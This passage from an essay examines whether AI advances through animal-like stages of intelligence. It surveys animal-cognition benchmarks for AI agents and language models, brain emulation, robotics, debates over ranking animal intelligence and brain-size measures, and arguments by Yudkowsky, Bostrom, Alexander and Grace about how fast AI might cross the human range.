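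Some failures had little to do with reasoning. Many agents ignored food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mainly with food on the ground. On tests with falling or supported food, the better entries scored lower on average than the simple agent. Animal tests depend on the subject being able to see, move and recognise food, and a program may lack any of these abilities.

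The competition also tested no animals, so its scores cannot place an agent at the level of a chick or a dog. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports that chimpanzees have learned to find hidden fruit in a different virtual world, so a direct comparison of animals and agents may be possible.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition entries on 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the programs 34%. The best program earned 49%. The two groups did about equally well on the two simplest levels, which involved going to visible food and choosing the better of two rewards, and both did badly with tools.

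The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and the limits of playing in a web browser. But the programs made some mistakes that time does not explain. They did significantly worse on a simple navigation task when the walls, floor and ceiling were an unusual colour, which suggests that they had learned to rely on irrelevant details.

Later work with the arena tested Dreamer-v3, a program that learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. It learned to press a button for food, a standard laboratory task for rats. On the full set of 900 tests, it would have placed 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, ahead of a hand-written program in 27th place. It had an advantage over the original contestants because its training included one variant of each task. But it trained for only 25 million steps, compared with the winner's 70 million, so more practice might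 have helped. Its world model was not enough to give it an animal's common sense.

### Language models in the maze

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same 40 tasks that the children had played, with three attempts at each. The models passed some tests on the first two levels and almost none on the later ones. They scored below the children throughout and never beat the ten best competition entries. Showing them a worked example first made no clear difference.

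The controls explain part of this. A model saw one image, then wrote a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw nothing more until the script finished. It could therefore turn straight past food off to one side. It also had at most 30 scripts per attempt, while the children and the earlier programs could adjust their movements continuously. The experiment therefore measured physical understanding and steering by written instructions together. All three models are now more than two years old.

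Newer models did much better on a different set of animal tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine laboratory tests for rats and mice into grids of text characters. The tests included mazes, a box with levers and a chamber where a signal warns of a shock. The models had to discover the goal from rewards alone. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

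The most striking change was in a maze with eight arms, four of which contain food. To succeed, the subject has to remember which arms it has already visited. The best of the smaller, openly available models succeeded 10% of the time, rodents about 70%, and Claude Opus 4.7 every time. But on the shock-avoidance test, most of the leading models succeeded only 10–40% of the time, against about 70% for rats. A simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions worked in which situations got 100% on that test and 0% on every maze.

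An overall score of 86.7% does not mean that the model is slightly better than a rat, for several reasons.

- Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, which used other procedures and other measures of success. No rodent took this version of the tests.
- The rodents' scores are what they reach after several training sessions, whereas the models had a single run.
- The models saw each test in three different layouts, and only the best result counts. Using one layout for everything lowers their scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could put Claude Opus 4.7 on either side of the rodents.
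- In the water maze, a real mouse has to swim until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. In the text version, the platform appears as a symbol on the map.

A model reading the text grid also skips much of the work a rat in a maze has to do, because the relevant information has already been picked out for it. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives the example of a driver who notices an odd rumble from one wheel and later asks a chatbot about it. By then, the driver has already picked out the relevant sound from everything else on the road.

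Even if one accepts the scores, their timing fits poorly with the staged-progress claim. GPT-5.2 scored 75.6%, slightly below the rodents, when it could already write software and solve hard mathematical problems. By this measure, AI reached roughly rodent level after it had passed most people at some kinds of intellectual work.

A high score can also hide a very different way of solving the problem. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for one kind of mind can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate another. Similarly, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, ran four AI models through human psychology experiments in an ordinary web browser. They found that finishing an experiment did not mean a model had reproduced the patterns of behaviour normally seen in people.

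### The embodied Turing test

A stricter test would require a machine to behave like the whole animal. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The name refers to Alan Turing's original test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. LeCun is one of the paper's 27 authors.

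The plan is to build artificial animals, starting with simple ones such as worms and working up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Nearly all animals move towards food and away from danger. More complex ones add skills such as combining sight with smell or finding their way back to a place, so each artificial animal could build on the last. Neuroscientists have also recorded the movements and brain activity of these species in detail, which gives engineers data to imitate and check their work against.

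The proposal bases a research programme on the idea that AI would progress through animal-level stages. According to the proposal, most of the work needed for human-level AI lies in matching animals' perception and movement, after which the step to human intelligence would be "considerably smaller". This reasoning is the evolutionary argument behind Moravec's paradox.

If this is right, the long stages would come early, while the machines were still like worms and mice. The step from a good artificial primate to a human-level machine might then be quick, which would be a problem for anyone counting on the stages for warning.

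The proposal's definition also makes it hard to treat the animals as successive levels of intelligence. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver does not have to leap through trees like a squirrel. Passing a test does not mean that a machine is generally as capable as the animal. A machine that builds dams faster and better than any beaver would fail, because an observer could tell it apart from a real one.

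Some work since then follows the plan quite closely. In 2024 a group that included Bence Ölveczky, who also co-wrote the proposal, trained a neural network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats had moved. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' brains better than any measurement of their movements did. This goes some way towards the standard for brain models proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which is that a model's internal activity should match an animal's as closely as one animal's matches another's. But the simulated rat was following recorded movements, so although it could walk and rear like a rat, it had no goals of its own.

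Meanwhile, AI made its largest gains without following the plan. The 2022 proposal attributed language models' trouble with causal reasoning to their lack of experience of the world. Such models have since proved major theorems without first being able to imitate a worm's behaviour. The claim that animal skills make up most of the work could still be true for machines that act in the physical world, but it was wrong about mathematics and programming.

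### Copying brains

AI would literally pass through animal stages if engineers built it by brain emulation, which means mapping the connections in an animal's brain and running a copy on a computer. Small brains are much easier to map than large ones, so engineers would emulate a worm first, then a fly, then a mouse.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map alone was not enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour, because it does not show how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals change it. In 2024, a Chinese team published a simulation that joined a model of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food much as a real worm does. The simulation reproduces one important behaviour but not others, such as learning, mating and laying eggs.

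In the same year, researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help extend the fly's mouthparts. The simulation treated all neurons as electrically alike and left out learning and most chemical signalling. One reader of guicost's post had thought a nearly accurate emulation of a fly's brain was plausibly about 20 years away. A wiring map is a large part of what such an emulation needs, but it doesn't reproduce a fly's behaviour by itself.

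The most detailed map of both wiring and activity in a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. Later that year, a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team had to fill in the wiring from general data about mouse brains, because nobody has mapped a whole one. The simulation reached mouse scale in the hardware sense, but it had no body and did not behave like a mouse.

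Brain emulation is progressing in the order the staged-progress claim predicts, with long gaps between stages. It took 38 years to get from mapping the worm's wiring to mapping the fly's. But other kinds of AI already exceed people at many tasks, so emulation is unlikely to be the first route to human-level AI, and its slow pace offers little reassurance that other routes will be slow.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

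Robots come closest to an animal's abilities in walking. A 2022 paper from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, describes a four-legged robot that completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers. It had learned in simulation to combine vision with feedback from its legs, so it could keep its footing when snow or tall grass made its vision unreliable. However, the program only converts a requested speed and direction into leg movements, while a dog also chooses its own goals and where to go.

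Handling objects has been harder. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside their training data. They put dishes in the sink and made beds, but still made mistakes. In November the company's next system folded laundry in real homes and made espresso with a professional machine. Learning from their own practice more than doubled the robots' speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

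π0.5 grew out of a model that had already learned from text and images. Its success is evidence against LeCun's view that engineers will have to start again without language. His former group at Meta tried the other approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. That is very little robot data for such a result, but moving objects around a table is also a much easier job than cleaning a kitchen.

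Neither result amounts to a cat-level robot. A cat in a strange house can jump onto a shelf, squeeze behind a sofa and remember where the food was without instructions, but it cannot make a bed or an espresso. The robots have been learning human household skills directly, often from demonstrations in which people operate them by remote control. But in August 2026 Unitree's founder still named poor generalisation as the main obstacle, so a robot that copes well in one unfamiliar kitchen may not cope in the next.

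## Whether animals can be ranked on one scale

The staged-progress claim uses animals as its levels of intelligence. It assumes that a dog is more intelligent than a mouse, and a person more intelligent than a dog, in a sense precise enough to place a machine between them. Zoologists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether such comparisons have an exact meaning and, if they do, which animals rank highest, even though few people would dispute these two examples in ordinary conversation.

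### The ladder and the tree

The idea of ranking all living things goes back to Aristotle, and later writers called it the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree, but many psychologists kept writing as if the ladder existed. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman gave learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, and classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". He described what happens to learning "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

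William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised the ranking of animals on a single scale in 1969. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) summarises their argument. Every living species is at the tip of a branch of the evolutionary tree, and no tip is higher than another. Rats and monkeys share an ancestor that lived some 80 million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since, so a rat is not an earlier stage of a monkey. Comparing a goldfish, a rat and a monkey therefore can't show the order in which mental abilities evolved. Dewey (2007), in an introductory psychology textbook, points out that ranking animals on a ladder wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

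This is a good argument against treating the ladder as a history of evolution, but it doesn't rule out a ranking. One can rank living species by height even though giraffes did not descend from mice. Intelligence is harder to rank because there is no agreed way to measure it, so the ranking may depend on which tests the researcher picks.

Macphail also argued that living animals could represent stages of intelligence only if every lineage acquired the same mental abilities in the same order, with each ability depending on the earlier ones. A goldfish might then have the abilities that a monkey's ancestors once had, without being one of those ancestors. Macphail saw little point in assigning two species to higher and lower grades if they had reached their present abilities by different routes. Some psychologists defend a version of the idea of stages. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*,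 a reply to Campbell and Hodos, argues for "integrative levels" as a modified form of the ladder.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. He proposed that researchers assume there was none until somebody demonstrated one. On this view, a goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee have the same general ability to solve problems, and humans are more intelligent only because they have language.

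His argument relies on what psychologists call contextual variables. An animal can fail a test because it isn't hungry enough, can't see the display properly or has wings when the task requires hands. Researchers cannot equalise these variables across species, because it makes no sense to ask whether a fish is as hungry as a rat. They can only repeat the experiment under many conditions to see whether the animal still fails, which takes so long that they rarely do it.

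In one of Bitterman's examples, rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward dropped to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming at the same speed. Bitterman took this to mean that rats form expectations and goldfish don't. But young rats that showed the effect clearly with milk barely showed it with pellets, and Bitterman later found that goldfish could learn the kind of association he had thought they lacked. Other supposed differences have shrunk in the same way. With suitable training, pigeons have pushed a box under a toy banana and climbed on it to reach the banana, a feat that had seemed to show insight in chimpanzees.

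The null hypothesis is hard to refute, which is its weakness. A defender can attribute almost any failure to some contextual variable that nobody has tested. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that two species are equal, particularly when the experiments are small. Macphail defined intelligence as a general ability to solve problems, so a specialised talent doesn't count. If a songbird learns its song and another bird can't, but the two perform alike on everything else, he would call them equally intelligent.

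Macphail's position has held up better than its first critics expected. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence: Macphail Revisited* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers on animals from eels to parrots. Nearly all the contributors agreed that species do not differ in the kinds of ability they have. Most rejected the stronger claim that species do not differ in degree either, and saw differences especially in how fast animals learn or how flexibly they use an ability. Differences of degree are enough to rank species if the same ones tend to do better on different tasks.

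### General factors within and across species

Psychologists test for this kind of consistency by looking for a general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, usually called g, accounts for around 40% of the variation in their scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for a similar factor in animals.

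The best evidence within a species comes from mice. Researchers typically give a group of mice five or more tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, picking out a smell or learning to avoid a shock. One factor usually explains 30–40% of the variation in their scores. It also predicts how well a mouse does on separate tests of reasoning, such as working out what a new object means by eliminating the familiar ones. In one experiment with 43 mice, the factor had little to do with running speed, balance or fear, so it is probably not just a measure of physical ability or fearfulness.

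The results for chimpanzees are less consistent. A test of 106 chimpanzees found no general factor, but a later test of 99, using most of the same tasks, did. Human children aged about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but clearly better at social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. In cleaner fish, scores on different tasks were almost uncorrelated.

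A factor of this kind ranks individual mice against each other. To rank species, researchers must look for a factor in species averages, which Burkart and colleagues call G. Robert Deaner and colleagues did this in 2006 by pooling earlier experiments that covered 24 groups of primates and nine types of test. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and the great apes outperformed every other group. In a 2007 follow-up, the factor was closely related to whole-brain size. Another group counted reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and one factor explained 65% of the variation.

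These percentages depend heavily on which species researchers include. Burkart and colleagues explain that a sample ranging from lemurs to apes will produce a stronger general factor than an equally large sample of close relatives. Researchers analysed 99 monkeys and apes from seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species were too similar and the individual scores too noisy. That is plausible, but it means the ordering of species is clear only when the differences between them are large.

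Critics also doubt that the factor corresponds to anything in an animal's mind. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) raises concerns about ranking species by cognitive ability at all. The first objection weakens theories of how intelligence evolved more than it weakens the ranking. Athletes who sprint fast also tend to jump far, and one can rank them by their decathlon scores without assuming that a single underlying trait produces those scores. But a decathlon has a fixed list of ten events, and no comparable list exists for animals.

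A third school holds that such a list would make little sense because each species has its own set of abilities. The psychologist R. B. Lockard wrote in 1971 that what people call animal intelligence is "an aggregate of special abilities", each evolved to deal with a particular problem in the animal's surroundings. Burkart and colleagues think that both schools are partly right and that animal minds combine specialised skills with general ones. The mixture varies between species, so they could be ranked on the general part, but with many exceptions.

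### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

A drawback of pooling old experiments is that laboratories tested different species in different ways. For *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) therefore organised researchers around the world to run the same two tests on 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. Both tests measure whether an animal can hold back an obvious but useless response.

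In the cylinder task, a detour test, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal has to resist reaching straight for the food. Each animal gets ten tries. In the A-not-B task, an animal finds food in container A three times, then watches the experimenter put food in A again and move it to container B. The animal gets one try and passes if it searches B first.

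Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53 among the 23 species that took both. Whole-brain size explained 43–60% of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on the average of the two tasks, and 55–68% among primates alone. That is a strong result for such a crude measurement, and it came from a large sample with uniform methods.

These results are weaker evidence for a general ranking than they appear. The Asian elephant had by far the largest brain in the sample but got the lowest score on the A-not-B task. Some species were represented by as few as six animals, each tested once, so one animal could change its species' score by 17 points. Across the 23 species that took both tasks, a model using body weight predicted the averaged scores almost as well as one using brain size, and the difference between the two models was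 clear only among primates. Primates that eat a wider variety of foods also did better, and in a model with both variables, dietary variety explained more of the variation in scores than brain size did.

The two tasks may also measure different things. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the scores of seven primate species on five supposed tests of self-control. The scores fell into two groups. One included A-not-B and a test of waiting for a larger reward, and the other included reaching around a transparent screen, which closely resembles the cylinder task. Seven species is a small sample for this kind of analysis, but parrots provide independent evidence of a split. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that parrots can wait for a better reward about as well as apes and crows, but do badly on the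 cylinder task.

### Brain size relative to the body

Ranking animals' intelligence by absolute brain size would put whales and elephants above people. An African elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three or four times as much as a human brain. Dividing brain weight by body weight doesn't give a reliable ranking either. BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015) notes that the brain makes up about 2.7% of a marmoset's weight and 2% of a person's, although marmosets are not among the brightest monkeys.

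In the 1970s the neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in a typical mammal of the same weight. With both weights in grams, the formula is

EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^0.667).

A 4-kilogram cat has an expected brain weight of about 30 grams. Its actual brain weighs about that much, so its EQ is close to 1. A 20-gram mouse has an expected brain weight of 0.88 grams and an actual one of 0.4 grams, so its EQ is about 0.45. The values below come from *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization*.

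| Animal | EQ |
|---|---|
| Human | 7.3–7.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.2–2.5 |
| Asian elephant | 2.3 |
| Gorilla | 1.4–1.7 |
| Fox | 1.6 |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 1.5 |
| Dog | 1.2 |
| Cat | 1.1 |
| Sheep and pig | 0.6 |

Humans have the highest encephalization quotient (EQ) by a wide margin, and EQ puts the mouse, cat, dog and human in the order that the staged-progress claim assumes. This is probably much of the measure's appeal. But EQ also puts the gorilla level with the fox and the lemur, which is hard to reconcile with the primate experiments, where great apes easily outperform lemurs.

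EQ changes with body weight even if the brain stays the same. If the cat in the example gained two kilograms, its EQ would fall from 1.0 to about 0.76. Jerison intended the formula for typical members of a species, but something similar can happen to a whole breed. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* (Minervini, Accogli and colleagues, 2016) reports an EQ of only 0.38 for pigs raised for meat. *Why big brains?* reports that wild carnivores' brain size has lagged behind their body size over evolutionary time. A carnivore's EQ may therefore show mainly that its ancestors recently grew or shrank. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) adds that comparing species by relative brain size assumes a stable relationship between brain and body across all of them, which earlier researchers had not tested.

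The exponent matters even more. An exponent of 0.667 describes how brain size rises with body size across mammals, but the extra brain an animal needs just to run a bigger body may follow a different exponent. *A farewell to EQ* estimates this second exponent at only about 0.27 by comparing males and females of primate species in which one sex is much larger. If the two sexes are equally clever, the difference in their brain sizes shows how much extra brain the larger body needs.

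The choice of exponent changes whether gorillas or capuchin monkeys rank higher. A gorilla weighs about 40 times as much as a capuchin, and its brain is about seven times as heavy. With an exponent of 0.667, the gorilla would need a brain 11.7 times as heavy to match the capuchin, so the capuchin ranks higher. With an exponent of 0.27, it would need one only 2.7 times as heavy, so the gorilla ranks well above the capuchin, as it does in experiments.

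Test results mostly count against EQ too. In MacLean and colleagues' data, EQ explained 33% of the variation in the averaged scores, far less than absolute brain size did. Their other measure of relative brain size explained only 3%. Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, examined a test in which 421 primates from 41 species had to remember for up to 30 seconds which of three cups hid some food. Larger-brained species did better, but EQ didn't predict performance. The larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, so the test partly measured attention rather than memory.

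Even so, absolute brain size does not work as a measure of intelligence for all animals. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a press release about his study, Deaner said that some correction for body size is probably needed. Men have larger brains than women on average without any consistent difference in IQ, and he found it hard to imagine that whales are smarter than people.

### Small brains that do well

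Birds are the clearest exception to the rule that bigger brains do better. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) report that these three members of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that brain size did predict scores among the birds. Bird brains have more neurons per gram than primate brains, so a gram of raven brain may contribute more to performance than a gram of ape brain. If so, animals could be ranked by brain size within each group but not across both.

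Other results suggest that the experimental setup affects performance on the cylinder task too easily. Great tits, whose brains weigh less than a gram, also did well, according to *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. So did cats, and *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* attributes differences in performance to the size of the apparatus rather than the size of the brain. Macphail warned about this kind of contextual variable, which can change a species' rank on the test.

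Food-storing birds are a better example of a real reversal in ranking. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and digs many of them up months later. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay. The nutcrackers were best at remembering where a spot of light had appeared on a screen. When the birds had to remember the spot's colour instead, two of the jay species did better than the nutcrackers, so the ranking of these species by memory depends on what they have to remember.

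A comparison based on total brain size could easily miss such specialised skills. Van Schaik and colleagues note that a specialised ability may need only a small network of neurons. Food-storing birds, for example, have a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain used for remembering places, but this adds little to total brain size. Researchers comparing many species also tend to choose tasks that don't favour any one of them, which makes reversals less likely to appear.

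In the most famous reversal, a chimpanzee outperformed people on a memory task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which he had to touch in the ascending order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals were visible for about two thirds of a second, Ayumu and a group of university students both got roughly 80% right. At about a fifth of a second, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

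But Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. Other researchers later trained people extensively, and those people matched his accuracy. Ayumu's mother, who had also learned the numerals, did worse when they were shown for less time, much as the students did. The experiment shows that one well-trained young chimpanzee can beat unpractised people at a demanding memory task, but not that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

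Bees pose the opposite problem, because they have very small brains but succeed at a task that sounds abstract. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to look at a colour at the entrance to a maze and then fly towards the same colour inside. The bees then matched striped patterns they had never trained with, and other bees carried the rule over from smells to colours. They seemed to have learned "choose the same" rather than "choose blue". In separate experiments, monkeys had to train with 128 pictures, and pigeons with 256, before they judged new pictures as "same" or "different" as accurately as familiar ones.

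That is not a good reason to rank bees above monkeys, because the tasks differed. The bees had to find something they had just seen, while the monkeys and pigeons had to compare two pictures and report whether they matched. Finding a match may require only neurons that respond differently to a recent stimulus, and a simple model of the bee's brain can do it. Two animals can pass tests with the same name in quite different ways, and a ranking by score would hide this.

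### The order that remains

The best-supported ordering is among primates. Great apes tend to do better than monkeys, and monkeys better than lemurs, on laboratory tests of learning, memory and dealing with objects. The broad pattern appears in several data sets, and brain size predicts it fairly well. The crow family and its relatives may have a similar ordering, though researchers have tested far fewer of these species. Between close relatives, such as nutcrackers and jays, the order can change with the task.

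Mice, cats and dogs are not primates, so this evidence doesn't directly support the levels people usually have in mind. A dog would probably beat a mouse on most tests that suited both, but a mouse can find its way through gaps in a wall in complete darkness, and there is no agreed way to score that ability. Even the primate studies mainly establish an order, with no natural unit for how far a chimpanzee is above a lemur, or a person above a chimpanzee.

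## The argument that AI would cross the human range almost at once

There is no agreed unit for the distance between a chimpanzee and a person, so anyone who draws the two on a line has to choose the spacing. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff starts with that choice. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he compares two diagrams. The everyday one runs from the "village idiot" at the left end to Einstein at the right, because people deal only with other people. His own puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and extends far to the right of them.

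He puts the village idiot and Einstein so close together because their brains are built alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks only a few "engine tweaks" separate them, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky blamed a cultural gap. He had first read about Jupiter Brains, computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he pictured those at the right-hand end. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. The example also doesn't help his case much, because on a line long enough to hold a Jupiter Brain, Einstein would look close to the mouse as well as to the village idiot.

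In a 2015 talk, quoted at length by Haas (2015) in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom described how AI might move through these levels over time. In his account, engineers work hard for many years to build a machine that gets around a cluttered room as well as a mouse. Reaching the level of a chimpanzee takes many more years, and reaching the level of the village idiot takes even more. But "a few moments later", AI surpasses the physicist Ed Witten, like a train that, in Bostrom's words, "doesn't stop at Humanville Station".

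Bostrom therefore accepts most of the staged-progress claim. In his account, AI reaches the level of a mouse and then that of a chimpanzee, taking years to get to each. People would have plenty of notice that something was coming, but almost no time with machines about as capable as themselves, which are the ones they would most want to practise on.

The argument needs three premises besides the assumption that a single line exists.

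1. The distance between two minds on the line reflects how much their designs differ.
2. The engineering effort needed to get from one to the other is proportional to that distance.
3. The effort arrives at a steady rate.

If all three hold, the time AI takes to get from one point to another is proportional to the difference in design between them. AI would then cross the human range in a tiny fraction of the time it took to reach it.

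The anatomical evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. A mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so a list of major brain parts would put the mouse beside Einstein as well. Counting neurons or genetic differences would separate them, but someone would have to decide how far apart each difference places them on the line.

One could also place minds by what they achieve. Most people, like chimpanzees, have contributed nothing to the theory of relativity, so this scale would put Einstein far to the right by himself, as Hofstadter wanted. Yudkowsky has objected that such a scale can produce a gap of any size. He wants the scale to measure whatever in a mind produces achievements, and he thinks society exaggerates small differences in it by giving people different jobs. If a virus killed so many clever people that the whole distribution of ability shifted downwards, he argues,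 the next generation would still have physicists, drawn from people who in our world might have managed a McDonald's. Universities would no doubt fill their physics posts, but nobody knows how much physics these people would do.

### The same speed with two spacings

The blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the effect of the spacing in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) with two invented scales, both loosely modelled on IQ. He supposed that computers start at rat level in 2020 and gain two points a year.

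| | Points, even spacing | Year reached | Points, bunched spacing | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| Weakest humans | 60 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |

(The years for the even spacing follow from the two-point rule. Alexander's own are five years later from the chimpanzee onwards, because he allowed 15 years for the first 20 points.)

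AI takes 70 years to get from the weakest humans to Einstein with the even spacing, but five with the bunched spacing, and only one of those five comes after it has matched the average person. By 2060 AI is as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the weakest humans. The order of the levels and the speed of progress are the same in both cases, so the leap comes entirely from the numbers assigned to the animals and people.

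Alexander preferred the bunched spacing because of how long evolution took. By his figures, it took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, about five million from chimpanzees to people, and no extra time to produce Einstein, who was a lucky variation on the existing design. But these figures don't give the bunched scale either. If 50 million years correspond to the 30 points between rat and chimpanzee, five million correspond to three, so people belong at 63. AI would then go from chimpanzee to human level in eighteen months instead of fifteen years.

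Evolutionary time is also a poor measure of engineering effort. It depends on generation length and on how strongly selection favoured intelligence, which have little to do with how hard the same improvement would be for an engineer.

Even with a real measurement, the spacing between species depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander tries the encephalization quotient, which he gives as 0.5 for the mouse, 2.5 for the chimpanzee and 7.5 for the human. The chimpanzee's figure is five times the mouse's, and the human's is three times the chimpanzee's, so the larger ratio is between mouse and chimpanzee. The larger difference is between chimpanzee and human, at 5 units compared with 2.

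The choice changes the forecast a good deal. Suppose AI needs 70 years to get from mouse to human on this measure.

| How AI improves | Mouse to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each year | 20 years | 50 years |
| By the same percentage each year | 42 years | 28 years |

The essay also compares brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The difference between the largest and smallest men's brains (450) is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's (550). The ratios are further apart, since the largest man's brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest man's, which is 2.1 times the size of the largest chimpanzee's. Alexander rightly treats brain volume as a very weak stand-in for intelligence, but a better measure still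 wouldn't settle whether to compare ratios or differences.

Effort might also increase in jumps, in which case the spacing could matter less. In one scenario from the FAQ, Google builds a human-level AI on hardware like that of AlphaGo, its Go program, and somebody then moves it to the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which was about 200 times more powerful. Even if the AI's thoughts stayed the same, it would think them 200 times faster. An artificial Einstein that had produced one revolutionary idea every five years would produce one every nine days.

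This works for any spacing, because the AI becomes far more productive without moving along the line. But it requires that the developer left a huge amount of available computing power unused. That was easier to imagine in 2016 than now, when the leading companies already train their models on the largest clusters they can get.

### Rocket cars with broken fuel tanks

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts agrees that the brains of the ablest and least able people are almost identical in design, but she denies that this makes it easy to build a machine that goes from one level to the other. The ablest people may simply be "better instantiations of the same design".

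Grace's analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. An amateur building her own car, which is still slower than any of them, might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon go hundreds. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, which the amateur's car lacks. Grace describes the difference between fixing the rocket car and making the amateur's car as fast as "an afternoon of tinkering vs. two centuries".

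A dead person's brain is a more extreme example of the same point. It can look very much like a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person long ago and did not surpass living people soon afterwards.

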